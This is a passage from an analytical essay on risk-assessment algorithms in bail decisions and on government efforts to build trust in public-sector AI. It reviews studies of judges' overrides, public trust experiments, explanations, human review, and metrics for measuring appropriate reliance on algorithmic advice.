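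The weaker judges also became harsher towards unrelated defendants after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Over the next four shifts, their release rate fell by an average of 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed.

These comparisons are suggestive, because the researchers can't reliably measure each judge's skill. But they fit the evidence from Allegheny that outside information can help people improve on a score. If a court responded to the 90% figure by forbidding overrides, it would lose the good overrides too, and it can't identify the good judges by how often they override.

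### What happened when a court tested the PSA

The Dane County trial tested whether having the PSA led to better decisions. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court commissioners who decide bail there received the PSA in a random half of hearings.

Randomisation lets the researchers compare errors between the two halves without knowing how many there were in either, because both contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released without bail. If commissioners with the PSA release two more of these people per 100 cases than those without it, they must have demanded bail needlessly from two fewer, even though nobody can identify which two.

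Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in commissioners' decisions, which contained about as many errors with the PSA's recommendation as without it. They also found no sign that commissioners were good at picking which recommendations to reject, whether the PSA recommended bail or release. These results cover only about 40% of the trial's cases.

The full trial had similar results. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that commissioners did respond to the scores. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, 45% were released without cash bail when the commissioner had the PSA, compared with 58% when the commissioner didn't. But 28% of all defendants in the PSA group were arrested again, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to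 chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't differ significantly between the groups either.

Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons. People with high scores in Dane County missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores, so the tool provided little useful information. Bail also seems to have made little difference. They estimate that it would change the behavior of only about 5% of defendants, who would misbehave if released without bail but behave if they had to pay it.

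If that is right, a score can be accurate and still not help, because it predicts what a defendant will do if released, while the judge needs to know whether bail would change what he does. Imai and colleagues therefore propose scores that take account of both. Bail is unnecessary for a defendant who will return to court anyway, and it doesn't benefit the public if he will commit a crime whether or not he pays. Bail can even be counterproductive, if imposing it leads someone into trouble he would otherwise have avoided.

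An early analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found weak evidence that commissioners followed the scores selectively. When given the PSA, they seemed more lenient towards women whatever the score, and stricter towards men with high scores. Albright cites research by Stevenson and Doleac and by Skeem and colleagues suggesting that judges may also respond to a score differently depending on the defendant's age or social class.

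### Why the two studies disagree about the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues conclude that an algorithm would make better decisions than most judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that replacing the commissioner with the Public Safety Assessment would make decisions worse, mainly because it would impose bail on more people who didn't need it.

The two studies reach different results partly because they measure different things. In the Dane County cases where commissioners didn't see the recommendation, they required cash bail 25% of the time. The PSA's recommendations would have required it 37% of the time. A rule that requires bail more often will nearly always require it needlessly more often, even if it ranks defendants just as well. Angelova and colleagues remove this effect by holding the release rate fixed, while Ben-Michael and colleagues keep it because they evaluate the recommendations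 as the county wrote them.

Both approaches are reasonable. It makes sense to evaluate the recommendations as they stand if a county is considering making them binding, but a county that could move the cutoff needs to know how well the tool ranks defendants by risk. In Dane County, the tool apparently didn't rank them very well.

The answer also depends on how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the commissioner is clearly better than the PSA if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better. For violent crime, the longer 2024 version of their paper puts the threshold at only 0.35, so the commissioner can be clearly better even if needless bail is considered less than half as bad as releasing a violent offender. The PSA was not clearly better at any ratio they tried.

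In Utah, where judges were harsher than the PSA, the pattern is roughly reversed. Decisions made with the PSA looked better, relative to decisions made without it, the more heavily Imai and colleagues penalized imposing bail.

### Reasons a score leaves out

A judge who overrides a risk score may be following the law, which often requires her to consider factors the tool omits. If a study counts only missed court dates or new arrests, her decisions could look worse because she considered those factors.

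Angelova and colleagues reply that this can't explain their results. In the city they studied, bail judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, and the court tells them so explicitly. Judges might still quietly pursue other aims, such as keeping people with jobs out of jail or being fair to different races, but the researchers found similar results within groups defined by race, age, education and the seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, treating white and non-white defendants of equal risk more alike.

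The objection is stronger in New York City. Under state law, the purpose of bail is to bring people back to court, and judges may not set it because they think someone is dangerous. But the same law requires judges to consider certain factors, which since 2022 have included a history of using or possessing guns and whether the alleged crime caused serious harm. Goh and colleagues accept that these factors are in some tension with the purpose of bail, but argue that judges should still use them only as far as they help predict whether someone will return to court. A judge could reasonably answer that the legislature is unlikely to have listed the factors if it wanted judges to ignore them whenever the statistics show no link to returning to court.

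Some of New York's overrides may be lawful but inaccurate, though that doesn't justify all of them. After the researchers allowed for differences in charges and criminal history, judges in the Bronx still followed nearly twice as many release recommendations in nonviolent felony cases as judges in Manhattan, and no lawful factor explains the gap.

Judges have even more freedom in sentencing. Angelova and colleagues point out that a sentencing judge may pursue several aims at once, and that the tools usually predict only some of what she may consider. For example, a judge may accept that a young man with a high score is likely to offend again, but give him a short sentence because she thinks his youth makes him less to blame. Comparing her with the algorithm at the same release rate would wrongly count this as a prediction error. The 90% figure, which comes from bail decisions, therefore shouldn't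 be applied to sentencing.

### Following advice to avoid blame

Some judges may follow a recommendation because it protects them. Newspapers can name a judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime, but nobody will know if she detains someone who would have behaved well. A recommendation to release lets her say that she did what the state advised.

Albright tested this idea on about 131,000 Kentucky cases from 2011 to 2013. Judges there could already hear each defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high) over the phone. In June 2011 the new law added the recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while the state kept calculating risk the same way. If judges used recommendations only as information about risk, the new one should have had no effect on judges who already knew the risk level.

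Decisions to release without money bail rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. Some of that rise might have come from judges who hadn't previously considered the risk levels, because the law also required them to do so. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, she finds that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cutoff. The recommendation also had a clear effect on decisions about people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom judges could recognize as low-risk without a tool.

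This is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without telling judges anything new about the defendant, but weaker evidence that blame is the reason. Judges may have followed the advice because it came from the legislature and they thought they ought to. Having to give even a short reason may also have discouraged some of them from overriding it. Albright supports her explanation with anecdotes, such as New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. After a man released on low bail killed someone, critics called for the removal of a district attorney in Milwaukee, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

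Fear of blame would also explain why the weaker judges in Angelova and colleagues' study became harsher after an unrelated violent case, as Albright notes. But it can't be the only explanation, because judges in that city rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, which exposed them to the criticism they supposedly feared. Even in Kentucky, the legislature's advice had a limited effect. Releases without money bail rose by 50%, but from such a low starting point that judges still required money from about half of the people the law recommended releasing without it.

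If judges follow recommendations to protect themselves, their reliance will depend little on the tool's accuracy, because a poor tool backed by the legislature would protect them as well as a good one. The state's choice of cutoff would also matter a great deal. If Kentucky had used the same scores but set the cutoff at 2 points instead of 14, its recommendations would probably have made judges harsher.

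### Too little deference or too much

Automation bias is probably not the main problem with risk scores in courts. Showing judges the PSA's recommendation changed only about six decisions in 100 on balance, and New York's judges rejected most release recommendations in violent felony cases. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges overrode a fairly good tool in the wrong cases, which did more harm than trusting the tool too much.

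Judges sometimes defer too much. In Dane County, commissioners demanded bail from more people with high scores, although the scores were poor predictors of who would misbehave, and the public saw no measurable benefit. But people deferred to official advice before computers produced it. Albright describes a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of cases in which officials had miscalculated the sentence recommended under sentencing guidelines. Judges gave longer sentences when the recommendation was too high and shorter ones when it was too low. A judge who follows a miscalculated recommendation is making the same error as one who follows a faulty algorithm, and warning her about artificial intelligence wouldn't help.

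Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3, an open language model released in 2024, the same facts about each Dane County defendant that the PSA uses and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It would have imposed needless bail much more often than the commissioner did. Newer models are far more capable but might not do much better, because those dozen facts barely predict who will misbehave. The researchers also didn't show the model's answers to a judge, so we don't know whether a judge would have believed them.

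Courts have already had trouble with language models in written orders. In October 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley released letters in which two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, explained errors in orders they had withdrawn or replaced that summer. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the rules of his chambers. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said the text had gone out before the usual checks.

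This is closer to automation bias than most uses of risk scores are. A bail judge who sees a score of 5 also sees the charge and the defendant's record, and usually has her own opinion. A judge who receives a fluent draft may have no competing answer in mind, and can't tell a false quotation from a real one without looking it up. Two orders can't show how common the problem is. Lawyers noticed the errors in both, and nobody knows how many other orders contain undetected errors.

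## What trust-building measures change

Officials work with a system's output, but most citizens know the system only from the news and from what the government tells them. A government worried about low trust can change what it says much faster than it can improve the system. It can advertise the benefits, pledge to follow ethical principles, list its systems in a public register or explain individual decisions. It can also promise that a person checks each case, teach people about AI or publish error rates. Researchers usually test whether such measures raise trust, but higher trust is desirable only if the system is reliable enough to justify it.

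### A test for campaigns

A trust-building measure helps people tell reliable systems from unreliable ones only if it raises trust in the reliable ones more. Suppose a government runs a campaign about the two fraud detectors described earlier, whose flags are right 69% and 16% of the time. Researchers show the campaign to a random half of a sample, then ask everyone to rate their trust in each detector from 0 to 100.

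| | Without the campaign | With the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Detector whose flags are right 69% of the time | 50 | 62 |
| Detector whose flags are right 16% of the time | 40 | 52 |
| Average trust | 45 | 57 |
| Gap between the detectors | 10 | 10 |

The campaign left the gap in trust between the two detectors at 10 points, so people are no better at telling them apart, even though the government could truthfully announce that trust rose by 12 points. A different campaign might raise trust in the better detector to 56 and lower trust in the worse one to 30. The gap would grow to 26 points, but a minister might call that campaign a failure because average trust would fall from 45 to 43.

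An equal rise in trust can still help if people trusted both detectors far too little. But the same campaign would raise trust just as much in an unreliable system, or in a good one that got worse the following year. Most experiments on trust-building can't show whether a measure passes the test, because they describe only one system or don't specify how good their systems are.

### Describing the benefits

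Advocates of publicity point to the harm that distrust can do. The OECD says that public resistance was a potential challenge in almost half of the government AI projects it reviewed, and warns that governments which delay may fall further behind private companies. Gilbert and Zandermann want political leaders to talk about benefits that people can relate to, such as quicker medical appointments and shorter commutes. Good results would then build support for using AI elsewhere.

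Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested a message of this kind on 1,198 people in Britain. Each person read randomly assigned versions of three short texts, about tax, welfare benefits and bail. Some versions described officials doing the work. Others described AI doing it and listed the advantages, and some of these added a paragraph warning that the government would become too dependent on AI, that people might be unable to challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

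Trust in government averaged 3.21 on a seven-point scale when officials did the work, and 3.71 when AI did it and the text mentioned only benefits. People still felt less in control with AI, and the average score for loss of control rose from 4.14 to about 4.50. Adding any of the three risks to the text lowered trust below the level for officials and raised the loss-of-control score to about 5.4. Between 66% and 71% of the people who read about a risk wanted the government to use less AI.

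The rise in trust may be partly due to how trust was measured. One of the two statements used to measure it was about the government making "quick and good decisions", and the text had just described AI making the government's work more efficient. A one-point rise in agreement with that statement alone could account for the whole half-point increase.

The experiment by Wuttke and colleagues suggests that an agency can raise or lower trust in the same system by choosing which facts to mention. A leaflet that listed only benefits could work equally well for a bad system. An agency that wants to be trusted also has a reason to leave out the risks, since mentioning a single risk more than cancelled the effect of the benefits. The experiment can't show whether publicity helps people tell good systems from bad ones, because it didn't vary how often the AI was wrong.

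Trust an agency gains in this way can do harm, because distrust often leads people to check a decision. Suppose 30% of the 9,800 honest claimants whom the fraud detector wrongly flags would appeal, and all of those appeals would succeed. If a campaign persuades a third of these people not to appeal, another 980 will be left with a wrong decision. The agency will also see fewer appeals and may conclude that its detector has improved.

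Gilbert and Zandermann acknowledge that overly optimistic stories and misplaced trust can cause harm and a backlash. The publicity they propose would pass the test if agencies promoted only systems that had done well in the trials they also recommend. But ministers usually announce systems before anyone has tested them on real cases.

### Pledges and labels

Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, tested pledges of the kind ethics guidelines recommend. In two survey experiments, all participants read about three Belgian government projects that used AI to spot damaged roads, predict tax fraud and track crowds through mobile phones. They also read that experts had raised privacy questions, and that it isn't always clear why a program reaches a decision.

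Randomly assigned groups then read more assurances. In the first experiment, for example, some people read that the government had hired independent lawyers to supervise the projects, or that it must always be able to explain the AI's decisions fully. In the second, some read that civil servants would check every project for possible discrimination, or that a blockchain would record each attempt to open sensitive data.

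These assurances made little difference to people's attitudes. Information about fairness and data security may have helped slightly, but the result wasn't robust. Kleizen and colleagues' presentation gives no effect sizes, so some of the pledges could have had small effects. People's existing beliefs predicted their answers far better. Those who worried about privacy trusted and supported the projects less, as did those who reported discrimination. One respondent recalled losing benefits because a computer had switched a date between the respondent and their mother.

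Ignoring a pledge can be sensible, because an agency with a carelessly built system can make the same promises as one with a good system, and citizens can't easily check either agency's promises. A large rise in trust from the Belgian pledges would have been more worrying than the actual result.

A label from an independent body could be more informative than a pledge, but only if the body tests systems and refuses the label to those that fail. If nearly every system gets the label, it does little to help people tell reliable systems from unreliable ones.

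Kleizen and colleagues also interviewed people in government and in campaign groups. Governments and their private partners were generally optimistic that safeguards in a particular project would make it trustworthy. The campaign groups paid little attention to individual projects and judged them by well-known failures elsewhere. The researchers conclude that ethics guidelines may be more useful for preventing such failures than for raising trust quickly. A guideline that makes a department test its software could eventually improve trust by preventing failures, even if citizens don't read it.

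### Registers and explanations

An agency can be open about an algorithm by letting outsiders inspect it or by telling people why it reached a decision. *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) compared the two approaches using stories about a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explanations increased trust more than access did, and some of the added trust extended to the human decision-maker. But the effects were not consistent across the two stories, so an explanation that reassures a visa applicant may not reassure someone suspected of fraud.

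Public registers offer access more than explanation, so Grimmelikhuijsen's results suggest that a register alone won't raise trust much. But in a 2025 study by Fang and colleagues, explanations again raised trust and access mattered too, according to FORRT's entry for *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* in an online atlas of replications.

A register could also lower trust by telling people about systems they had never heard of. *From explainability to trust* (de Meijer, 2023), a master's thesis at Delft, used a survey experiment to explore both positive and negative effects of registers. Lower trust would be a good result if the newly discovered systems were poor. But readers can't tell whether they are if the register leaves out error rates.

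Explanations may raise trust whatever they contain. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on software that makes recommendations to people using digital police services. The second, with 1,005 participants, tested explanations that told people specifically how to get the outcome they wanted. The researchers concluded that explanations of any kind strengthened people's trust, their intention to rely on the software and their trust-related behaviour.

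Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may be responding to the government's effort to explain. People can reasonably judge a police force by that effort, since a force that explains itself may well be careful with its software too. But the effort is a poor guide to whether a single recommendation is right, because an unhelpful explanation of a wrong recommendation would reassure people about as much as a good explanation of a right one.

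### When explanations hide errors

A large experiment on consumer credit is a much better test, because participants had to judge both right and wrong decisions. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 UK adults five decisions on imaginary credit applications, two right and three wrong. Participants knew the algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for accepting right decisions and challenging wrong ones.

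Participants were randomly assigned to different explanations. The simplest listed all the data available to the algorithm and its sources, and compared the applicant with past applicants. Fuller explanations covered only the data the algorithm used, but also showed how important each item was. The fullest added the exact rule behind the decision.

| | Data only | Importance of each item | Importance and exact rule |
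|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% |
| Accepted a correct rejection | 94% | 93% | 93% |
| Challenged a rejection based on false data | 92% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged a rejection based on a single item | 77% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged a rejection that ignored important items | 51% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | 76% | 76% |

On average, participants who saw only the data accepted 95% of the algorithm's right decisions and 27% of its wrong ones. Those who also saw the exact rule accepted 95% of the right decisions and 39% of the wrong ones, so the fullest explanation only made people accept more mistakes. Participants who saw the rule were also more confident that they could challenge mistakes, so an agency that relied on a satisfaction survey would probably have chosen one of the worse explanations.

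In one of the wrong decisions, the algorithm rejected someone who earned £180,000 and was using only 11% of the available credit. It considered only whether anyone had opened a debt-collection account against the applicant in the past two years. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see the rule concentrate on whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule makes sense. A clear explanation of Robodebt's income averaging could have had the same effect. It would have let a claimant check the arithmetic, which was correct, without necessarily making her question the averaging.

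False data were much easier to spot. Participants could compare the algorithm's record with the applicant's profile and see that only one mentioned a debt-collection account. A benefit claimant could also spot errors if the agency sent her the facts it had used, because she knows better than the agency when she was working.

The experiment doesn't show that agencies should stop explaining decisions. Every participant received at least a list of the data, so we can't tell how people would have done with no explanation. The researchers also defined a wrong decision as one that disagreed with their own prediction of missed payments, and a lender could reasonably refuse someone for other reasons. But any agency that plans to explain its decisions could run a similar test, with a mix of right and wrong decisions, before using the explanations on a large scale.

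### Promises of human review

People tend to say that human oversight would make them more comfortable with AI. In *Ties of Trust* (2025), participants rated a language model tool's analysis of political speeches as more accurate when they learned that humans were involved. But in one group, ratings didn't rise when participants learned that data journalists had checked the results, possibly because people doubt that anyone can judge politics objectively. Average ratings also fell from 3.9 to 3.17 over three questions about charts that no longer let participants read the speeches behind them. Some people may want a human reviewer mainly because they can't check the material themselves.

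Promises of review have done less in other experiments. Kleizen and colleagues told some participants that trained civil servants would thoroughly evaluate the AI's results before making a final decision, and this had little effect. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (2025), Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan told some British participants about a procedure for redress after an unfair rejection. These participants believed the procedure existed but were not significantly more willing to let AI decide claims.

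This seems to conflict with the earlier British experiment in which removing the right of appeal clearly reduced support. But those participants compared pairs of systems. People may value a right of appeal when they see that another system lacks it, and think little about it when judging a system by itself.

Whether the promise should reassure people depends on how many false flags the reviewers reverse. Suppose two agencies use the fraud detector that wrongly flags 9,800 honest claimants, and a person checks every flag at both. If the first agency's reviewers reverse 90% of the false flags, 980 honest people will still face an accusation. If the second agency's reviewers reverse 5%, 9,310 will. Both agencies can truthfully promise that a person checks every flag. The promise raises trust equally in both, so it fails the test, even though the first agency may deserve all the trust it gains.

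Allegheny's workers caught many scores that were too low, but the Los Angeles caseworkers seldom caught wrong advice. A citizen who hears only that "humans remain in control" can't tell whether the staff handling her case are likely to catch the system's errors.

Reviewers also can't correct errors they never see. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on how public bodies should check their AI systems, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. The fraud detector's reviewers see only its flags, so even perfect reviewers would miss the 200 fraudulent claimants it didn't flag. An agency could make its promise much more informative by saying which cases people check and how many errors they find in a sample where the right answers are known. If the results were poor, the agency would have a good reason to improve the review before advertising it.

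### Teaching people about AI

The OECD found that people who say they know more about AI expect more from their government's use of it. Gilbert and Zandermann found that people who use AI weekly are more positive about it, after allowing for demographic differences. They propose inviting the public to visit institutions that use AI, broadcasting lectures and opening a national centre with interactive exhibits.

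The OECD's evidence is correlational, so it can't show that lessons or exhibitions would make anyone more confident. People who like technology are more likely to read about it, and people comfortable with computers may both claim to understand AI and expect it to work well. The OECD also recognises that greater awareness could make people more worried about the risks.

Even if education does raise confidence, it should be judged, like any other measure, by whether it helps people tell which systems are more reliable. People can't learn which of their government's systems make the most mistakes from a lecture on how chatbots predict the next word. In the American experiments on failed algorithms, knowing more about AI didn't stop people from generalising from one system to the next. In Belton and colleagues' study, about 85% of participants who saw the fullest explanation could identify the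 most important item, compared with 67% of those who saw only the data, but those who saw the explanation still got worse at spotting wrong decisions.

A lesson about error rates might do better. People could learn to ask what share of a system's flags are right and how many cases it misses, then practise on examples like the fraud detectors. Teachers could test the lesson by asking pupils to compare two unfamiliar systems. The lesson would make people more suspicious of a detector advertised as 90% accurate if only 16% of its flags were right, which a department hoping to raise trust may not want.

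### Publishing error rates

Error rates have an advantage over the other measures because an honest agency has to report a worse figure for a worse system. Dong and colleagues tested whether people respond to such figures in decisions about welfare benefits. Participants rated who should decide claims, from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely an AI). The AI was always at least as fast as the public servant, but it could wrongly reject more claims.

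Participants became less willing to use the AI as its error rate rose, and more willing as it got faster. In the United States, 506 people answering for themselves each judged 36 combinations of speed and accuracy. On average, they accepted a wrong-rejection rate 2.4 percentage points higher in exchange for a decision one week sooner. In Britain, 739 people judged 20 combinations and accepted a rate 5 points higher for each week saved.

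The British participants also said how their trust in the government would change if it replaced public servants with each version of the AI. Their trust was more strongly correlated with changes in accuracy (about 0.4) than with changes in speed (about 0.2). They therefore trusted a government less if it adopted a less accurate system, which is what a measure has to achieve to pass the test. This is better evidence than a rise in average trust, although the systems were imaginary.

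The study's design probably made accuracy more influential than it would be in a press release. Participants saw many versions of the AI in quick succession, each with a comparison to public servants. The Germans who had no such comparison hardly reacted to a performance figure. This is another reason for an agency to publish its system's error rate alongside that of its officials, and preferably alongside that of the system's previous version too.

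Even good performance figures may not persuade everyone. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, the British participants' average answer was 45 out of 100, slightly in favour of the public servants. People can have reasons besides accuracy to prefer a human decision, so this preference isn't necessarily a failure of calibration.

People may also respond to differences in error rates between groups. *Algorithmic Inequality, Contestability, and Policy Support*, a registered plan for a survey experiment with about 12,000 people in Italy, would tell some participants about unequal error rates in an algorithm that allocates vouchers. The researchers predict that learning about the inequality will reduce support for the algorithm. Participants could then give up lottery tickets in return for an explanation, an appeal or an independent audit. This trade is a useful check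 on surveys in which almost everyone says they want an appeal, because respondents to those surveys give up nothing by saying so.

### Evaluating a real campaign

All of these experiments are easier to control than a government campaign. Survey participants read a message once and answer questions a few minutes later, whereas a campaign runs for months, competes with news about the same agency, and has to reach people who don't want to read about it. A message that works in a survey may therefore have no lasting effect, and repeated experience of a good service could affect trust more than any text.

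Some governments already track public attitudes, and the OECD cites the British tracker survey as an example. Such surveys can show whether average trust rises after a campaign, but not whether the campaign caused the rise. They also cannot show whether people have become better at distinguishing reliable systems from unreliable ones, unless the questions cover particular systems whose reliability is known.

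An agency could inexpensively evaluate the open days that Gilbert and Zandermann propose. If more people apply than it can take, it could choose visitors at random and ask everyone who applied how far they trust two of its systems, one much more reliable than the other. Staff would have to show visitors both systems, including some of the systems' mistakes. If visitors saw only the more reliable one, they might leave with a higher opinion of the agency without learning that the other system existed.

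The agency should separately report the answers of people who depend on the service. In Dong and colleagues' studies, benefit claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide claims, by nearly 6 points out of 100 in both countries. Non-claimants also overestimated how willing claimants would be, even in the British study, where the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Officials who have never claimed benefits could easily make the same mistake and approve a campaign that reassures people like themselves but not claimants, whose payments the system can stop.

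## How appropriate reliance could be measured

A training course or an open day helps if people then rely more on right advice and less on wrong advice. To find out whether they do, an agency has to record both what people did with the advice and whether it was right. Several popular measures leave out whether the advice was right, so an official who accepts almost anything can score well on them.

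Questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system did follow its advice more often, but their answers explained only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Trust ratings are still worth collecting. In *Adjust for Trust* (2026), Srinivasan and Thomason asked doctors to make 30 diagnoses with a simulated assistant and to rate their trust in it after each one. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The ratings predicted which mistake a doctor was likely to make, but the researchers had to know the correct diagnoses to count the mistakes.

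### Following advice

An ideal record of a case contains the official's decision before she saw the advice, the advice, her final decision and the right answer. The common measures use different parts of this record.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions |
| Switch rate | Decisions switched to the advice ÷ cases where the first decision differed from the advice |
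| Weight of advice | Distance from first estimate to final estimate ÷ distance from first estimate to advice |
| Overreliance | Wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice |
| Underreliance | Right advice refused ÷ all right advice |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first decisions corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first decisions that met right advice |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first decisions kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first decisions that met wrong advice |
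| Sensitivity (d′) | z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted) |

The agreement rate is the easiest measure for an agency to calculate, because its files already contain the advice and the final decision. But as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, it doesn't distinguish relying on a system from happening to reach the same answer. Suppose a caseworker and a system each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 68% of files even if she never looks at the advice.

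The switch rate avoids this problem by counting only the cases in which the official first disagreed with the system. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that researchers drop the other cases because nobody can tell whether a person relied on advice that matched their first decision. But the switch rate doesn't show whether switching was wise, since an official who switches half the time could be adopting only right advice or only wrong advice. Few agencies could calculate the rate, because few ask staff to record a decision before the advice appears.

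Weight of advice measures reliance when the answer is an amount. If a caseworker first estimates an overpayment at £400, the system says £600 and she settles on £550, she has moved £150 of the £200 towards the advice, which gives a weight of 0.75. The formula doesn't use the true amount. It also ignores direction, so she would get the same 0.75 if she moved away from the advice to £250. If her first estimate had been £600, the formula would divide by zero. Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their review of reliance measures, which would turn her 0.75 into 1.33.

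### Right advice and wrong advice

Researchers need to know the right answers to measure overreliance (accepting wrong advice) and underreliance (rejecting correct advice). They need to report both, because an official can avoid underreliance entirely by accepting all advice, or overreliance by rejecting it all.

Even so, researchers disagree about which cases to count. Suppose a caseworker thinks an honest claimant is committing fraud, the system then wrongly flags the claim as fraudulent, and she decides against the claimant. According to Raees and Papangelis, the traditional approach counts her decision as overreliance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, leave the case out because the advice may have made no difference. Cabitza and colleagues count it as "detrimental reliance" rather than overreliance. Of the 22 experimental papers in the review,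 ten take the traditional approach, ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, and two follow Cabitza and colleagues.

Studies also use different denominators to calculate overreliance. Suppose an official disagrees with the system in 100 cases, the system's advice is wrong in 20 of them, and she accepts it in 10 of those 20. Srinivasan and Thomason would put her overreliance at 50%, because they divide by the 20 cases where the advice was wrong. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides by all 100 disagreements and gives 10%. A reader comparing two studies could easily mistake this difference in formulas for a difference in behaviour.

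Schemmer and colleagues propose reporting both relative AI reliance, the share of wrong judgments people correct after right advice, and relative self-reliance, the share of right judgments they keep after wrong advice. They tested the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, saw an AI's verdict, and then judged again. The researchers chose the reviews so that half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. When the AI gave no explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%.

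When the AI's advice was wrong, participants kept 72% of their right judgments and switched on the other 28%. They switched about as often when the advice was right (30%), so I doubt Schemmer and colleagues' reading that the 72% shows participants were good at recognising wrong advice. They were mostly reluctant to change their minds. Another group, who also saw which words had influenced the AI, did a little better at telling right advice from wrong, switching 39% of the time when it was right and 31% when it was wrong.

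A single score that combines the two rates can also be misleading, because if most advice is right, people can improve the score just by accepting more of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the study found no evidence that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

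Signal detection theory separates an official's general willingness to accept advice from her ability to tell right advice from wrong. It assumes that each piece of advice gives her an impression of how sound it is, and that she accepts the advice if the impression passes her threshold. Right advice tends to seem sounder than wrong advice, but the impressions overlap. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong advice, measured in standard deviations.

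To calculate d′, researchers convert each acceptance rate into a z-score, its position on a normal curve. A rate of 50% has a z-score of 0, and a rate of 84% has a z-score of about 1. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0, whether she accepts 10% of each or 90%. Her threshold for accepting advice is c = −½ × [z(right advice accepted) + z(wrong advice accepted)]. The more readily she accepts advice, the lower c is. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that evaluations based on accuracy and agreement alone can miss a change in this threshold.

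The theory assumes normal curves of equal width, which may not suit every task. The calculation also fails when an official accepts all or none of the advice, because the z-score is then infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which is to add a half to the number accepted and one to the total. This correction heavily affects the result when there are few cases. For example, an official who accepted none of five pieces of wrong advice would count as accepting 0.5 of 6, or about 8%.

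### Two officials

A high d′ doesn't guarantee good decisions. Suppose a system proposes a benefit amount for each claimant, and two officials decide whether to accept its figures. Official A accepts 90% of correct figures and 70% of wrong ones. Official B accepts 60% of correct figures and 10% of wrong ones. When either official rejects a figure, she works out the amount herself and gets it right half the time.

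| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| **System right 90% of the time** | | |
| Advice accepted | 88% | 55% |
| Cases decided correctly | 87% | 76.5% |
| **System right 50% of the time** | | |
| Advice accepted | 80% | 35% |
| Cases decided correctly | 55% | 62.5% |

Out of 100 claims, the 90% accurate system gets 90 figures right and ten wrong. A accepts 81 of the right figures and seven of the wrong ones, so she follows the system 88% of the time. Because that rate is close to the system's accuracy, her reliance looks almost perfectly calibrated, even though she accepts most of its mistakes. She works out the other 12 claims herself and gets six right, which brings her total to 87.

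B is much better at spotting wrong figures and accepts only one of the ten. But she rejects 36 correct figures and then gets half of those claims wrong. Her caution causes more errors than it prevents, because the system makes so few mistakes. B does better than A when the system is right only half the time, because there are many more mistakes to catch. They do equally well when it is right two-thirds of the time.

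At 90% accuracy, both officials do worse than someone who accepts every figure without reading it. B could do better than that person by lowering her threshold for accepting figures. If she kept the same d′ but accepted 99% of right figures and 79% of wrong ones, she would decide 90.6% of claims correctly. An inspector who measured only overreliance would think B had become reckless, even though she would be using her judgment as well as she could. With the 50% accurate system, B's original threshold is already close to her best one.

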